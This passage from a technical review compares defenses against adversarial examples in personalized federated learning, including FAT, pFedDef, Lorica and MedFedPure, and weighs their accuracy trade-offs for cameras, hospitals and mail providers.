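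The 35 points may not come from tuning alone. Every independently tuned system also trained its networks on separate data, so the regression can't separate the two effects. On FMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, independent tuning had no significant effect, and robustness was already about 94 percent without it.

The method is also hard to apply to personalized federated learning. It assumes that participants don't share weights during training and that the attacker doesn't know any network's weights. To vote, each mail provider would have to send its customers' messages to the others or keep copies of all their filters. If they kept copies, a hostile provider would have a copy of the whole system to attack. A federation can easily let clients tune their own training settings, as this method does, although averaging their weights would remove some of the differences between their models.

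### When low transfer is a bad sign

Models can also differ because some have learned spurious features, which predict the label in a client's data without being a real reason for it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) study these features in *Personalized Federated Learning with Spurious Features*. For example, if most of the blond people in a client's photographs are women, a model may learn to identify gender from hair color. When spurious features differ between clients, the global model tends not to learn them, but a client's model can learn them when the client fine-tunes the global model on its own data.

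Their 2021 workshop paper, *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning with Spurious Features*, includes a test with colored MNIST digits, in which the link between color and digit varied from client to client. Accuracies are in percent:

| Model | Color matches the digit as in training | Color contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 98.9 | 70.4 |
| Fine-tuned with their method | 95.1 | 87.0 |

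As fine-tuning went on, adversarial examples crafted on the global model fooled the personal models less often, and the gap between the two kinds of test image widened. A model that relies on color can ignore changes to a digit's shape, so attacks crafted on the global model stop fooling it. An attacker could still fool the personal model by changing the color, even though this would look like a successful defense in an attacker-by-victim table.

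Their method therefore encourages transfer. The client crafts adversarial examples on the global model and penalizes differences between the personal and global models' outputs on them. A second penalty, like Ditto's, keeps the two models' weights close. The sensitivity term and other diversity defenses are meant to do the opposite.

A drop in transfer is more convincing if the model also withstands direct attacks better and stays accurate on data where a likely shortcut fails. A mail provider whose spam mostly comes from one campaign could test its filter on spam without that campaign's usual footer. If accuracy falls sharply, the low transfer may come from the shortcut. The test is incomplete because the provider has to guess the shortcut, and because the global model will probably learn it too if every client has the same one.

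### Cleaning inputs at prediction

*MedFedPure* protects a client's model while it is in use. Its detector hides parts of a scan and reconstructs them. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold, the system treats the scan as suspicious and passes it to a denoising network, which cleans it more heavily the more confident the detector is. Other scans go straight to the classifier, whose design is based on pFedDef.

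On brain scans with and without tumors, the paper reports that accuracy under strong attacks rose from 49.5 to 87.3 percent, with a clean accuracy of 97.7 percent. The starting figure is surprisingly high, because a strong attack on an undefended two-class model usually drives accuracy close to zero. Either the baseline already had some protection or the attack was limited. The paper's attack also targets only the classifier, whereas an adaptive attacker would look for changes that the detector misses or that survive the cleaning.

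False alarms matter too. If a hospital processes 1,000 scans, one of them altered, and the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of the unaltered ones, the hospital will clean about 50 genuine scans, and risk erasing small lesions in them, to catch one attack.

### Comparing the options

The accuracy figures in these papers can't be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, FAT's accuracy under a peer's attack was 30 percent in Kim and colleagues' tests and 82 percent in Xiong and colleagues' tests with even data. Kim and colleagues allowed the attack to change each pixel by up to about three times as much, and the data and networks also differed.

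Even for the smaller budget, 82 percent is high. With evenly split data, an attacker's model should be nearly the same as the victim's. Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network kept only 54 percent accuracy when attacked directly with that budget. The reason may be that Xiong and colleagues' attacker used a surrogate without the defense.

Papers also define robustness differently. Andreina and colleagues count a prediction as robust if the attack doesn't change it, even if it was already wrong. Kim and colleagues count only predictions that are correct under attack. A model that is right on 80 percent of clean images and whose predictions never change under attack would score 100 percent by the first measure and 80 percent by the second.

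The table compares the options on what their own tests support:

| Option | Attacker tested | Clean accuracy | Computation | Communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, trace and sensitivity terms together | Malicious client | Not reported | At least three times ordinary training | Unchanged | An abstract without robust accuracies |
| FAT | Peers and an outsider | 1 to 13 points lost on CIFAR-10 | Up to six times ordinary training | Unchanged | Two separate federated studies |
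| pFedDef | Peers, colluding peers and an outsider | From 10 points lost to 3 gained, compared with FedEM | Three base models plus adversarial examples | Three models per round | One study, three data sets |
| Lorica | White-box, and grey-box from the public network | 11 points better than FedAvg with TRADES on CIFAR-10 | Less than full adversarial training | Up to 68 times faster uploads | Four data sets, doubtful attacks |
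| FAT with the filter of Xiong and colleagues | A peer's surrogate | From 3 points lost to 3 gained, compared with FAT | FAT plus a decomposition of each image | About the same | One study, two data sets |
| Diverse models with voting | An outsider | 13 points below an ensemble of seven on CIFAR-10 | Every model runs for each prediction | Needed at prediction unless clients hold copies | Large gain on one data set, none on the other |
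| *MedFedPure* | White-box on the classifier | 97.7 percent on brain scans | A detector for every input, cleaning for some | As for its classifier | No adaptive attack described |

Whether a defense is worth its loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. If a share q of all inputs are attacks, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

On CIFAR-10, FedEM has a clean accuracy of 0.76 and a robust accuracy of 0.13, while pFedDef has 0.66 and 0.48. pFedDef therefore loses 0.10 on clean inputs and gains 0.35 on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 22 percent of inputs are attacked (0.10/0.45). But mistakes under attack may do more harm. If each does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, pFedDef is the better choice once attacks exceed about 0.3 percent of inputs.

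### Small devices

Suppose a thousand cameras train a small image network together and can use at most twice the computation of ordinary training. Ten-step adversarial training on half the data needs six times as much and the trace penalty about three times, so both exceed the limit. Input noise adds almost no computation, so it is a good starting point. The federation should next test adversarial training with new examples every tenth pass, which takes 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training. It should keep the adversarial examples only if they protect better than noise under a full-strength attack.

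If 600 of the 1,000 cameras can't make adversarial examples, the other 400 could alter 70 percent of their data. If every camera has the same amount of data, 28 percent of the total would then be altered. Those 400 cameras need to record scenes like those the other 600 record.

Fine-tuning a few added weights works poorly on a small network. In Qi and colleagues' preliminary test, an 18-layer network reached 47 percent robust accuracy with this method and 54 percent with full adversarial training, although the method helped the transformers. Fine-tuning added weights makes sense on vehicles or other devices that run a large pretrained model. On a computer used in self-driving cars, Lorica cut the time for a training pass with the largest transformer from 2,410 to 1,380 seconds.

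### A few hospitals

Five hospitals with good computers have enough computing power for full adversarial training, so their main concern is clean accuracy. A loss of 10 points, as pFedDef had on CIFAR-10, would mean 100 more wrong readings in every 1,000 scans. The hospitals should set a strict limit on that loss and begin with FAT at a small budget. They should then fine-tune locally, still using adversarial examples, which should help preserve robustness. If they start from a large pretrained network, they could compare this method with Lorica's, using attacks with stated budgets.

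Shortcuts are a particular risk here. If one hospital scans most of its suspected tumors on the same machine, its personal model may learn to recognize the machine. The hospital should test the model on healthy scans from that machine and tumor scans from other machines before it treats low transfer as a good sign.

Detection and cleaning could add a second layer of protection if radiologists can always see the original scan and the system withstands an attack on all its parts at once. Unlike adversarial training and cleaning, randomized smoothing offers a guarantee against very small changes to the scan.

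### Many clients with unlike data

The fake-news results are the closest guide for forty mail providers whose customers disagree about what counts as spam, since both tasks sort text into two classes. FAT is a poor choice for these providers, because its accuracy on fake news was 0.61 on clean inputs and 0 under a peer's attack. pFedDef reached 0.79 and 0.52. Attacks are also common in mail, so a defense becomes worthwhile sooner than it would in a hospital.

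However, local adversarial training reached 0.79 and 0.48 without any sharing. A large provider should therefore try training on its own first, because joining the federation may add only a few points and requires sending three models per round. A small provider with too little mail to train a good filter has more reason to join. If three base models require too many resources, FAT with local fine-tuning is the next option to test, although Kim and colleagues tried it only on CIFAR-10.

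Protection also varies widely between clients. Under a peer's attack, pFedDef's accuracy on fake news had a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.32 between clients, so some providers would be far less protected than the mean suggests. Each provider should check its own column of the attacker-by-victim table before deciding. Providers that remain exposed can try the noise and trace terms one at a time, keeping each only if it improves that column. A provider that also tries the sensitivity term needs to test whether its filter relies on shortcuts, because the term can lower transfer without making the filter better at recognizing spam.
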